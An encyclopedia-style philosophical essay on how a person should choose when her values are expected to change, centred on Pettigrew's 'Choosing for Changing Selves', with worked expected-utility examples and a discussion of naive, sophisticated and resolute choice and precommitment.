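# Decision theory for agents whose values change over time

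## One chooser, several sets of values

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what each option will bring. In its standard form, expected utility theory, an agent's choice should depend on what it believes about the world and how much it values the ways the world might turn out. The theory assumes that those values are settled, but people's values change with age, with a job, or with a first child, and often the person can see the change coming. The problem of choosing for changing selves is what such a person should do, where a "self" means a person as she is at one time, with the beliefs and values she has then.

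Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018 manuscript; the 2019 book changes some of the examples) describes a woman called Aneri who has two offers, a place on a police training programme and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. At present she values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation post leaves some room for self-direction, though much of it consists of following protocols set by other people. Police work leaves very little. If her values stay as they are, the conservation post will suit her and police work will frustrate her. But she knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, and she expects that police training would make her value conformity more. She would then be content as an officer, and police work would fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work would fit her current ones.

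Which values should she use to decide? She could use those she holds when she chooses, or those she will hold when she lives with the choice. She could also favour whichever values she holds for longest, or give each set some weight, in which case she would need to justify the weights.

The story is doubtful as a description of police recruits. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, which Pettigrew cites alongside the case, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues questioned 39 trainees of an English police force in the second week of training and again nine months later. In the second week, before the job was likely to have affected them much, the recruits already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other Britons in their age range. None of these values changed by a statistically significant amount over the nine months. This hardly proves that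 policing leaves values unchanged, because the sample is small, the full course lasts two years, and a stable average can hide individuals whose values changed in opposite directions. But the results do suggest that people choose jobs that already suit them. Bardi and colleagues found clearer signs of adaptation among Poles who had moved to Britain and whose whole surroundings had changed. Pettigrew uses emigration as one of two examples in a later summary of the problem, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). The argument doesn't depend on whether policing actually changes people's values, since Aneri only needs good reason to expect the change.

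Philosophers were asking this question before it had its present name. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, asked how a person could arbitrate between the claims of her past, present and future selves, and cited Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) and an unpublished paper by Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, attacked the theory that reason requires each of us to serve our own long-term interest. The theory treats the difference between two people as supremely important and the difference between two times in one life as unimportant, and Parfit thought that combination could not be defended. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, suggested that ordinary decision theory suits middle-sized choices but may fail for very big ones, an idea she had sketched in *Opting* (1985). Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discussed someone who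 will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she does not. According to the Oxford University Press blog (2021), L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) brought attention to such choices, though Ullmann-Margalit had seen the problem earlier. Pettigrew came to the question through Ullmann-Margalit, Bykvist and Paul, after years of wondering whether to adopt a child.

### Expected utility theory

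The theory starts from a set of acts, of which the agent will perform exactly one, and a set of states of the world, of which exactly one is actual. The agent has a credence in each state, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, on the supposition that she performs a given act. For any one act these credences add up to 1. She also has a utility function, which gives each outcome (an act together with a state) a number for how strongly she values it, all things considered. The value of an act a is then

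V(a) = Σₛ P(s‖a) × U(a & s)

Here P(s‖a) is her credence in state s supposing that she does a, U(a & s) is her utility for doing a in state s, and Σₛ sums the products over all states. V(a) is the act's expected utility, an average of its possible utilities weighted by likelihood. According to the theory, she should choose an act with the highest expected utility. If several tie, she may choose any of them.

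In Pettigrew's example, a learner driver must decide whether to practise for a test four weeks away. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.8 if she practises and 0.4 if she does not, and that the evenings lost to practice lower her utility by two points whether she passes or fails. The third column of figures, U′, is used below.

| Outcome | Credence, given the act | U | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise and pass | 0.8 | 8 | 17 |
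| Practise and fail | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't practise and pass | 0.4 | 10 | 21 |
| Don't practise and fail | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |

On the figures in column U, practising has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, and not practising has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. She should practise, because the better odds of passing are worth more to her than the evenings.

The theory doesn't support reading these numbers as amounts of something, so we can't conclude that passing after practice, at 8, is four times as good as failing without it, at 2. Column U′ doubles every figure in column U and adds 1. The expected utilities become 13.8 and 11.4, so practising still wins, as it would if we multiplied every figure by any positive number and then added the same number to each. Since the two columns lead to the same choices at any credences, we have no more reason to treat one than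 the other as the true record of what she values. But the same two outcomes are 17 and 5 in column U′, and 17 is not four times 5.

Temperature works the same way. In Celsius, the number for a city at 20° is twice the number for a city at 10°, but in Fahrenheit the same two cities are at 68° and 50°. Whoever drew up the scale chose where zero lies and how big a degree is. Changing the scale preserves the order of the outcomes and the ratios between gaps. In both columns, the gap between failing unprepared and passing after practice is three times the gap between passing after practice and passing without it (6 against 2, 12 against 4). Even this much structure is a substantial assumption about the agent, because it amounts to accepting the axioms for choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down in the 1940s.

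The missing zero and unit do no harm when there is only one self, but they cause a problem when we compare two. If we double the numbers that represent the later Aneri's values, every choice she would make by those values stays the same, but her contentment in the police appears to double relative to her present self's contentment in conservation work. So the claim in her story that one job would fit her later values slightly better than the other fits her present ones already assumes a scale that both selves share, which expected utility theory does not supply.

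### Where the formula needs a date

The formula has one utility function, U, with no date attached. If Aneri's utilities when she chooses differ from her utilities five years later, she can use either set, and the theory as it stands has no rule for choosing between them.

The philosopher Sarah Moss replied to Pettigrew that the puzzle is an illusion. Aneri's utilities today reflect everything she cares about today, including how much she cares about what she will value later. If she wants to defer to her later self, her utilities already reflect that. Whether the reply works depends on what one takes a utility to be. On the constructivist view, an agent's preferences come first. If her preferences between acts meet certain conditions, a representation theorem shows that she can be described as if she were maximising expected utility with certain credences and utilities, which exist only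 as parts of that description. Pettigrew grants that the reply is right for a constructivist, since an agent's preferences already sum up everything that moves her, including her regard for what she values at other times.

However, he is a realist, who holds that credences and utilities are real states of mind that explain our preferences. He argues that deliberation seems to work this way. New evidence first changes what we believe, and a new experience may change what we value, and our preferences between options then follow. He wants a theory that a person could use while making up her mind, and the realist order is the natural one for that purpose. Because his argument depends on this intended use, it need not persuade a constructivist who only wants to describe choices. But the constructivist's reply gives Aneri little help. She has not yet settled which job she prefers, and the constructivist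 can tell her only that her preference, once she has one, will reflect the right regard for her later self.

The realist can then distinguish local utilities from decision-making utilities, and most of the later debate depends on this distinction. A local utility is what a self values at a particular time. Aneri's local utilities today give moderate weight to both conformity and self-direction, while her local utilities as an established officer would give a good deal more to conformity and less to self-direction. Her decision-making utility is the one she ought to put into the formula when she chooses, and it may not match her local utility at any one moment. Views differ on how decision-making utilities should depend on local ones. Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the local utilities of all her selves, while a defender of present values would use only today's.

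### What counts as a change of values

A preference between jobs can flip without any change in values. Suppose Aneri learns that the local force lets its officers design their own community programmes. She may now rank police work first, though she values self-direction exactly as before. Only her credences about where she would find it have changed, so in the formula P has changed but U has not. Expected utility theory handles this easily, and Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, observe that most models of rational action allow preferences to change only in this way. Changes of belief also don't set selves at odds the way changes of value do. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that Pettigrew uses only the agent's present credences because, if they are defensible, they have already taken the agent's other credences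 into account.

Changes in what gives a person pleasure are easier to mistake for changes in values. Pettigrew imagines someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream more by Friday. On Monday, a friend offers to deliver one of them on Friday. She should obviously choose the chocolate, and her Monday self has no cause for complaint, because all week she values the pleasure of eating, and only its source changes. He compares this to holding pounds or dollars while the exchange rate moves, when what one wants throughout is purchasing power. He treats the case of Erik the same way. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love it now but probably won't at ninety, and his tastes at ninety are what matter because that is when he would take the trip.

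Bricker offers a way to tell such cases from real conflicts. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A diner who orders a huge meal may want dessert afterward, but only if he still wants it when it comes. Given a future in which he no longer wants it, he would choose to go without, so his present and later selves agree. Aneri's case is the same if she wants a life with room for self-direction only so long as she goes on caring about self-direction. But if she would rather keep that room even in a future where she had stopped minding its absence, her present and later selves disagree about that future, and no further detail about what she will enjoy removes the disagreement.

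Temptation is different again, because the person's values stay the same and her action departs from them. The learner driver resolves to practise but watches television instead, though she still ranks passing the test above an evening's viewing. To tell temptation from a change of values, it is better to ask whether the person was doing what her own values recommended at the time than whether she regrets it later, since regret follows real changes of value too. Bricker describes a man who achieves everything he set out to do in youth and looks back on it with disgust in old age. He was not tempted, because he acted on the values he had at the time, whereas the learner acted against hers. Some psychologists and economists would dispute this description and say that a tempted person's preferences really do reverse for an hour, which would make the learner on the sofa a very short-lived self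 with values of her own. How we describe her affects what she may do about the temptation. If her values are constant, asking a friend to hide the remote control helps her do what she wants at every moment, even when she is reaching for it. Fernando's pension scheme, by contrast, lets him commit irrevocably to giving a tenth of his payments to charity once he retires. He would like that now, but he expects that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Signing up would bind a man who, when the time comes, sincerely and on reflection disagrees.

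How a real change of values comes about matters a good deal. Aneri would bring hers on by her own choice, as new parents and emigrants often do, and Bricker noticed that this creates a difficulty. Telling her to do whatever best satisfies the values of her life as a whole is no help if those values depend on what she does. She would have to compare different sets of values as well as different outcomes. Fernando's change will happen whichever form he signs. The same is true of the worker in Burri's example, who at twenty is delighted by a job full of travel and at forty would rather stay at home. Both know what their later selves will think, and that won't depend on what they decide now. Other changes are unexpected. A grave diagnosis can change what someone cares about, and a person who takes a job for the pay can find only years later that she has taken on the outlook of the trade. Pettigrew's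 Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band and valuing the emotional side of life above everything, then abruptly stopped caring about either and turned to particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. She could not have planned for the change, so her question is whether what she wanted for all those years should count for anything now.

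## Is there one fixed standard behind changing values?

If some measure of value stayed the same while Aneri's values appeared to change, expected utility theory could handle her decision without modification. The measure might be something she wants all along, her own opinion of which values to have, or an objective fact about what is worth wanting.

### Tastes that never change

Economists have gone furthest with the idea that values only appear to change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) read the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains. We don't argue about them because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The usual reading is that argument has to stop when it reaches a difference of taste. On Stigler and Becker's reading, an economist who sees behaviour change should look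 for a change in prices or incomes, and keep looking if none is obvious.

To make this work, Stigler and Becker changed the objects of choice. In their model, people don't ultimately want the goods they buy. They want what they can produce with those goods, which the model calls commodities. A household maximises

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ)

where each Z is the amount of one commodity, produced from market goods together with the person's time, skills and other inputs. The function U never changes, but the cost of producing each commodity does.

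Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's model, the man produces "music appreciation" from hours of listening and from skill, and past listening adds to the skill. He therefore needs less time to produce a given amount of appreciation, and he consumes more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the user's later capacity to produce euphoria. If he won't accept much less euphoria, he will take more and more heroin even as each dose gives him less. Advertising, on this account, changes what buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, about how much of a commodity such as prestige a product will give them. Stigler and Becker also explain why the young adapt faster than the old when a country develops. Older people have already invested in skills that suit the old way of life, and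 they have fewer years left to benefit from new ones.

Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. That is a weak test, because anyone can fit fixed tastes to almost any change in behaviour by assuming an unobserved skill or stock of capital. Even so, the assumption of fixed tastes is common in standard models of rational choice, as Dietrich and List (2011) observe. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) shows what one gives up by accepting it. He compares a model in which only the agent's information changes with more permissive models, the last of which also lets her fundamental desires change.

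Someone forecasting demand for concert tickets may not care which description is true, but Aneri does, because she has to know what her constant values are to choose by them. Such values are easy to identify in the ice cream case from the last section. The eater wants the pleasure of eating all week, and Pettigrew shows how to value a whole week by it. Suppose that one week brings lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate on Friday, and another brings the same two tubs in the reverse order. The first week is better, because each tub arrives when the eater will enjoy it more. To compare the weeks, we work out how much pleasure each moment contains and combine the amounts, perhaps by adding them. The same method gives little value to Erik's trip to the theme park at ninety. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. The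 joke depends on his judging future broccoli by his present tastes.

It is harder to say what Aneri wants all along. Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always wants to get what she endorses at the time. This gives her a way to decide, though it can look like a mere relabelling because what she endorses still changes. For each possible career, she can ask how far each moment gives her what she endorses at that moment, then add up the results, so that each self's values count for its own part of her life.

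Pettigrew has two objections. The first concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. She knows that while she is writing, she will badly want to have finished a book, but will care little for the work itself and nothing for half-written novels. She also knows, from talking to writers, that the desire to have written a book fades once the book exists. The project would therefore never give her something she wants at the time, so the sum gives her no reason to start. Yet it would surely be rational to spend those years working toward what she then wanted most. People also work for things they know they won't live to see.

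His other objection is that the method makes it too easy to change one's values. Police work would end up suiting Aneri very slightly better, so the sum requires her to join the police, however far her values would have to move. It would also favour learning to want no more than one's circumstances allow. Pettigrew doubts that a person really values something if she would give it up for any outlook that her life would satisfy a little better. He doesn't think present values should rule out every change, since people should be able to outgrow them. But the sum gives Aneri's present values no special standing, even though they are the values she holds when she chooses.

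A defender can answer the objection about Chinara by letting each self judge whole lives instead of moments. While she is writing, each of her selves places a high value on a life that contains a finished novel, and those judgments count even if her later selves don't care about the novel. Writing the book may then be the better choice. Pettigrew accepts this reply, which James Willoughby pressed him to consider, because it amounts to a version of his own proposal, an equally weighted average of all the selves' utilities. However, a defender who gives this reply concedes that values do change, since Chinara's earlier and later selves now disagree about the same life and only the average of their utilities stays constant.

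The reply also doesn't answer the objection about Aneri. Suppose that as a conservation officer she would rate her life at 7 in each of the next forty years. As a police officer, she would rate it at 3 for the first year, until her values changed, and at 7.5 for the other thirty-nine. If each year's self counts equally, the police career is better, with an average of about 7.4, and the values she holds when she makes the decision get only one fortieth of the weight.

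### Preferences about preferences

Giang values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and talks about, and he sees no value in frivolity. When his friends joke, he could join in and would enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Still, he would like to be a little less serious. His friend Gail seems to him to have the balance right, and he is sure that if he spent more time with her, his preferences would gradually match hers.

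Here there does seem to be a standard for judging the change. Giang has first-order utilities, which measure how much he values seriousness and frivolity, and second-order utilities, which measure how much he values having one set of first-order utilities or another. Pettigrew considers the proposal that people with changing values should defer to these higher-order utilities, which is close to one of Ullmann-Margalit's. This gives the right answer for Giang, which is to see more of Gail. It would have similar implications for someone who now prefers to remain childless but would rather be a person who wanted to adopt.

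The simplest version of the rule is to bring about whichever values one would most like to have. Pettigrew suggests it may be better to weight each set of first-order utilities by the second-order utility of having it, and choose the act with the highest total. But this version needs a fixed zero, which a utility scale doesn't have. The invented figures below show what happens when we add 10 to the second-order utilities.

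| Possible values | Utility of adopting | Utility of not adopting | Second-order utility | The same, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of a willing parent | 9 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Those of a contented non-parent | 2 | 8 | 1 | 11 |

With the original second-order utilities, adopting scores 4 × 9 + 1 × 2 = 38, and not adopting scores 4 × 5 + 1 × 8 = 28. With the shifted utilities, adopting scores 148 and not adopting scores 158. The person's attitudes are the same in both calculations, but the advice is reversed. To use the weighted version, we would need a reason to put zero in one place rather than another.

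Even the simple version fails if the higher-order preferences change as well, and Pettigrew points out that they often change in step with the lower ones. Someone without children may be glad that she prefers not to have them, then become a parent and be just as glad to have a parent's values. She has two sets of second-order utilities and still has to decide which to use. The same problem arises if she would always rather have the values she lacks. She could turn to her third-order preferences, but these may change too, and few people have any. Pettigrew's example of a third-order preference is a man who wishes he preferred Handel to *The X Factor* and hates himself for the snobbery of wishing it. Preferences above the third order are far-fetched, so a person may run out of higher-order preferences before finding a stable one.

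His deeper objection is that nothing gives the higher level authority over the lower. Suppose someone believes that the temperature is below 15°C and disbelieves that it is below 30°C. She should change something, but she could give up the belief, the disbelief, or both. Likewise, Giang could resolve his inner conflict by becoming less serious or by accepting his seriousness. Reflection may help if his preferences are muddled, for instance if they are circular. Once they are in order, it is unclear whose values we should use to judge whether further reflection had improved them.

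David Strohmaier, who reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2021, thought that higher-order utilities deserved more than the three pages they receive, especially since they return later in the book. A defender of higher-order utilities could begin with an addict who wants to stop wanting the drug. We readily side with this wish over his craving, and naturally take it to represent what he really wants. But he probably also has first-order values that support the wish, such as his health, his work and his family, all of which the drug is damaging. Without such support, as with the man who would like to like Handel, we have much less reason to side with the higher-order wish, so it seems to matter because of the reasons behind it. Giang's wish to be less serious is also one of his present values, so a person who acted only on present values could follow it too, without giving it authority over the others.

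### One true measure of value

The remaining proposal places the standard outside the person. On the objectivist view, which Pettigrew associates with the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, there is one correct utility function, and what we call a person's values are her estimates of it. Blandine used to be confident that playing in a band was worth a great deal, and she has changed her mind. New parents often talk this way when they say that holding the baby taught them the importance of family. In symbols,

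U(a & s) = Σ P(OU) × OU(a & s)

where OU is a candidate for the correct utility function, P(OU) is the person's credence that it is the correct one (supposing that she does a), and the sum runs over all the candidates. A change of values is then a change of belief.

This looks like progress, because philosophers already have theories about how present beliefs should take account of future ones. Bas van Fraassen proposed the best known, the Reflection Principle, in 1984. It requires a person's present credence in any claim to equal her expectation of her future credence in it:

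P(X) = Σᵢ P(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(X)

Here each Pᵢ is a set of credences she might have at some later time, and P(Pᵢ) is her present credence that she will have it. If she is sure that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident now. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, she should be 65% confident now. The idea is that her later self will know at least as much as she does now.

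Pettigrew applies the principle to Effie, who is twenty and deciding whether to join the army. She is indifferent now, but she expects to have strong feelings about soldiering by thirty. She thinks those feelings are equally likely to be for or against it, whatever she decides. Suppose there are two candidates for the correct measure of value, A and B, which agree about civilian life and disagree about the army.

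| | Enlisting | Staying a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if A is correct | 9 | 5 |
| Utility if B is correct | 1 | 5 |
| Effie now (credence 0.5 in A) | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she admires soldiering (credence 0.9 in A) | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she disapproves of it (credence 0.1 in A) | 1.8 | 5 |

Her expectation of how she will rate enlisting at thirty is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, which is how she rates it now. Pettigrew proves that if someone satisfies the Reflection Principle, and thinks that which measure is correct has no bearing on which state of the world is actual, her present valuation of every act will equal her expectation of her later valuation. She doesn't have to choose between her present and future values, because they lead to the same decision.

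Fernando's case is different, because he knows that he will move from favouring charity to favouring his children. By the Reflection Principle, he ought to favour his children already. But the principle has exceptions. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will be confident that she is floating in outer space, but that gives her no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker principle, which requires deference only to future credences that are rational and rationally reached. He suggests that we naturally see Fernando's change as irrational, in which case Fernando should ignore it and sign up for the donations. That is a harsh view of a father who comes to put his children first, but the published book makes the verdict easier to accept by having the later Fernando want portraits of himself and his pets instead.

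The case of Fernando's partner, Franklin, shows that even the weaker principle is too strong. Franklin can commit part of his pension to health or educational charities. He now prefers health but knows that by retirement he will prefer education. He regards both preferences, and the drift from one to the other, as reasonable. His later self will be no better informed, so he has no obvious duty to adopt that preference early. Pettigrew compares him to an analyst whose evidence about a stock market crash supports any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. If she starts at 0.45 and knows that she will drift to 0.46 without learning anything, she can stay at 0.45 for now.

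What she should do instead depends on how good a guide to the truth the other opinion is. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, in which ten people with the same evidence judge a series of hypotheses. Nine of them always agree and are always right, and the odd one out changes unpredictably. Suppose that you judge a hypothesis to be true, so that your credence in it is 0.9, and then ask someone at random, who judges it false. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of meeting a dissenter was 0.1, and if it is false the chance was 0.9. By Bayes' theorem your new credence should be

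(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If the person had agreed with you, you would have known that you were in the majority, and your credence should have risen to 1. If the others in the room are your own future selves and you hear from the dissenter, you should not ignore that self, but you also should not adopt its credence of 0.1, even though the Reflection Principle would require it.

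So objectivism can do without the Reflection Principle. Franklin should treat what he knows about his later opinion as evidence, revise his present credences, and act on the result. He may stay with health, switch to education, or end up somewhere between, depending on how far he trusts his later judgment. Pettigrew thinks this is fair to the later Franklin, provided both selves are trying to discover the same truth. If I choose for a group that shares my aims, the others may complain that I estimated the facts badly, but I haven't neglected anything they care about. If our aims differ and I use only my own, they can complain of unfair treatment, however carefully I took note of theirs. Franklin's later self could make the same complaint if there were no correct utility function for both selves to estimate.

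Pettigrew rejects objectivism because he finds it extremely implausible that there are as many facts about value as it requires. He agrees that there are some, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. But objectivism also requires facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity and whether physics is better than music. Since utilities represent strength as well as order, there must also be facts about how much better one is than the other.

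An objectivist might reply that such facts may exist even if we don't know them, and that the correct function may rank many good lives exactly equal. But exact ties are not very believable. If life in the police and life in conservation were exactly equal in value, an extra £50 a year would make one of them better, and few people torn between two careers would accept that £50 settles the matter. An objectivist could also say that Aneri's objective good is having what she cares about at the time. This is a single standard, but it is the same one that failed in Chinara's case.

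An objectivist can give a better answer by making a weaker claim. Pettigrew mentions a more liberal objectivism, which would no longer represent a person's values by a single utility function. An objectivist could then hold that the facts rule out some ways of valuing things and leave a range of others permissible. Such a view handles well a case from Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but she knows that in retirement she will prefer to give the money to charity. It seems reasonable for her to favour her later values because they are morally better. It seems equally reasonable for Fernando, whose present values are the morally better ones, to favour those. Burri suggests adding to Pettigrew's average by giving morally better values more weight. This also suits an objectivist,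 because it favours values for their content and not for when the person holds them.

How much this helps depends on how wide the permissible range is. If no permissible utility function ranks the portraits above the charity, Fernanda has her answer. But a range wide enough to be believable will surely include some functions that favour conformity and others that favour self-direction. So Aneri could know every fact about value and still have to decide whether to act on her current values or the ones she expects to acquire.

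## Acting on present values alone when later selves will disagree

If there is no fixed standard behind her changing values, Aneri could use the utility function she has on the day she chooses. This is the orthodox answer among economists. She can still care about her later self, just as a father who chooses by his own utilities can spend Saturday at his daughter's football match, since her happiness is one of the things he values.

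As Moss pointed out in reply, a constructivist needs no further argument for acting on present values alone. A realist such as Pettigrew does, because he sees using only today's local utilities as one of several ways to arrive at decision-making utilities, all of which need a defence.

Caring about a later self is also different from giving her a vote. In the last section's example, Aneri now rates conservation work at 7 and police work at 3, while her later self would rate a conservation career at 7 and a police career at 7.5. Suppose her present utility for a career is her own rating plus k times her later self's, where k is how much she cares about her later self's satisfaction. Police work wins only if 3 + 7.5k is greater than 7 + 7k, which requires k to be greater than 8. If she cares less than that, she should turn the police down. If she doesn't care at all, k is zero, and the rule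 of present values gives no grounds for criticising her.

### Reasons that depend on who is acting, and when

Parfit developed this rule in *Reasons and Persons* as the present-aim theory. In its simplest version, each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires. A deliberative version replaces these with the desires we would have now if we knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit preferred a critical version, in which some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. A defender of this version could insist that Aneri ought to care about her future, so a k of zero would be a mistake. But the mistake would be in her present values, and her later values would still count only to the extent that her corrected present values gave them weight.

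Parfit argued against the self-interest theory, which says that each of us should do whatever would be best for us over our whole lives. Suppose a utilitarian asks a believer in this theory why she doesn't give strangers' interests the same weight as her own. She replies that reasons depend on who is acting, so a benefit to a stranger need not be a reason for her. A defender of present aims then asks why she should give up something she wants today for something she will only want in twenty years. She can't easily answer that reasons hold equally for everyone affected, because she has just denied it. She must explain why reasons can depend on who is acting but not on when. Parfit found an early form of this argument in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who noticed that an egoist and a utilitarian face matching questions.

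This doesn't prove the present-aim theory, because one could instead give up the dependence on persons and become a utilitarian. One could also defend the middle position, most obviously on the grounds that my self in twenty years will still be me and the stranger won't. Parfit spent the next part of his book arguing that identity can't justify so much, since what matters in survival is a matter of degree. So the argument about who and when is weaker on its own than it looks, because anyone who thinks personal identity is a deep fact has a reply to it.

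In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel rejected the view that only present desires give reasons. He held that reasons are timeless: if I will have a reason to do something, I have a reason now to prepare for it. Someone who will be in Rome in six weeks will then have a reason to speak Italian, so she has a reason to start learning it today, even if she has no present desire to study. If only present desires gave reasons, she could foresee the difficulty, feel no wish to prevent it, and rationally do nothing. Nagel thought such a person would be cut off from her own future, because she would not be treating the present as one time among others in a single life. He made a similar argument about other people. Parfit's argument against the self-interest theory therefore doesn't apply to Nagel's view, on which the force of reasons depends on neither persons nor times.

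The Italian lessons are a persuasive example, but they don't involve a conflict of values. The traveller wants to be able to order dinner in Rome both before she leaves and once she is there. Timeless reasons are less help to Aneri. If her later self's reasons to value conformity and her present reasons to value self-direction both hold now, she must still weigh them against each other. Nagel saw this difficulty. He described someone who now values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years, and he allowed that this person might be so convinced his later values are worthless that he would refuse them any claim on him. That would be consistent with timeless reasons, but only because the man thinks his present values are correct at every date, not because he holds them now.

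A third position, often called time-slice rationality, holds that what it is rational for you to do or believe depends only on your state of mind at the time. Brian Hedden defends it in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). On this view, your beliefs about what your other selves think or want matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden argues for it partly from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine destroyed someone and built two exact copies, each copy could work out what to believe and do without first learning whether she was the original person, so it would be odd if the norms of rationality depended on the answer.

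On the time-slice view, a person who changes her plans every month may get very little done without ever being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a case a "dynamic choice problem" when a series of choices serves someone's concerns badly, though each choice seems well suited to them. Hedden compares such a series to several people each acting sensibly and leaving one another worse off. We can regret the result even if no single choice was irrational. Time-slice rationality doesn't make present desires the only source of reasons, since a person could be required now to consider her later selves, as she might be required to consider her neighbours. But it makes it hard to argue that she must adopt her future preferences now merely because they will be hers, just as knowing her neighbours' preferences doesn't require her to adopt them.

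### Choosing when a later self will choose differently

A later self who disagrees with a plan will often have decisions of her own to make, and may use them to undo it. Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) gives the standard example, and Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* sets it out as a decision tree. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. If she tries it, she can either stop while it is still harmless or continue and become an addict.

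```
First choice
 ├── Abstain
 └── Try ── Second choice
             ├── Stop
             └── Go on (addiction)
```

Today she ranks trying the drug and then stopping first, abstaining second, and addiction last. She is certain that once she has tried it, she will prefer continuing to stopping. No chance events are involved, and she learns nothing new between the two choices.

A naive, or myopic, chooser picks the plan that looks best today and assumes she will carry it out. She tries the drug, meaning to stop. At the second choice she again acts on her current preference, which is now to continue, and she ends up with the outcome she originally ranked last.

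A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the end of the decision tree. She predicts that if she tried the drug, she would keep taking it at the second choice. Trying it would therefore lead to addiction, and the plan of trying it and then stopping is not really available to her. Today she prefers abstaining to addiction, so she never tries the drug.

Suppose instead that she tries the drug and then stops because that was her plan, although by then she would rather keep taking it. She is a resolute chooser, and she gets the outcome she ranked first.

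| Chooser | First choice | Second choice | Outcome's place in today's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Try | Go on | Last |
| Sophisticated | Abstain | Does not arise | Second |
| Resolute | Try | Stop | First |

The naive chooser's mistake comes from failing to account for her later behaviour, not from acting on her present values. Expected utility theory takes into account her beliefs about what will follow from each act, including what she will do later. As an illustration, trying and stopping could have a utility of 10, abstaining 6 and addiction 0. If her credence that she would stop is p, trying has an expected utility of 10p, so she should try the drug only if p is greater than 0.6. The naive chooser behaves as if p were 1, while in Hammond's example it is 0. Hedden similarly argues that a person's options at a given moment are only the decisions she can make at that moment. At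 the start, the naive chooser could therefore choose to try the drug, but not to "try and then stop".

Naive and sophisticated choosers can make the same choices even when their tastes change. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which someone planning her consumption of a single good reaches the same plan by either method and never revises it. A fixed utility function could then represent her plan even though her tastes change. In the drug example, the two methods lead to different choices because the preference that flips is the one that decides the second choice.

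### Precommitment and consistent planning

Twenty years before Hammond, the economist Robert Strotz described the sophisticated chooser's predicament in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a consumer who must spread a fixed stock of goods over time and who gives less weight to satisfactions the further off they are. Unless the consumer discounts at a constant rate, his best plan today will generally not be his best plan later, even though he has learned nothing new and his tastes have not changed unexpectedly. Strotz saw nothing irrational in the consumer's dropping yesterday's plan, because today "he is a different person with a new discount function", but it would be irrational for him to ignore the fact that he will keep dropping his plans.

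An agent who expects his later selves to disagree can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, in which he removes later options or attaches a penalty to them so that his later self will do what he wants today. Strotz's examples include savings clubs that pay poor interest, insurance policies, joining the army, and marrying in order to settle down. He admitted that he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. People who precommit tend to regret it later, at least for a while. Strotz thought this was to be expected, since there would be no point in precommitting without the prospect of regret.

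When no such device is available, the consumer can use consistent planning. He rejects every plan that he knows he won't follow and picks the best of the rest. The sophisticated drug user abstains because she reasons this way. If a clinic could guarantee that she would stop in time, she could have the outcome worth 10 instead of the one worth 6, so precommitment would be worth up to 4 points to her.

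The best-known case comes from the *Odyssey*, from which Strotz took his epigraph. In the decision tree in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast, in which case he will get home but suffer some humiliation. Or he can sail past the sirens unrestrained and then choose whether to stay on their island or continue home. He would most like to hear them freely and sail on, but he predicts that he will stay if he is free. Since he would rather be humiliated than never see Ithaca again, he has his crew tie him to the mast.

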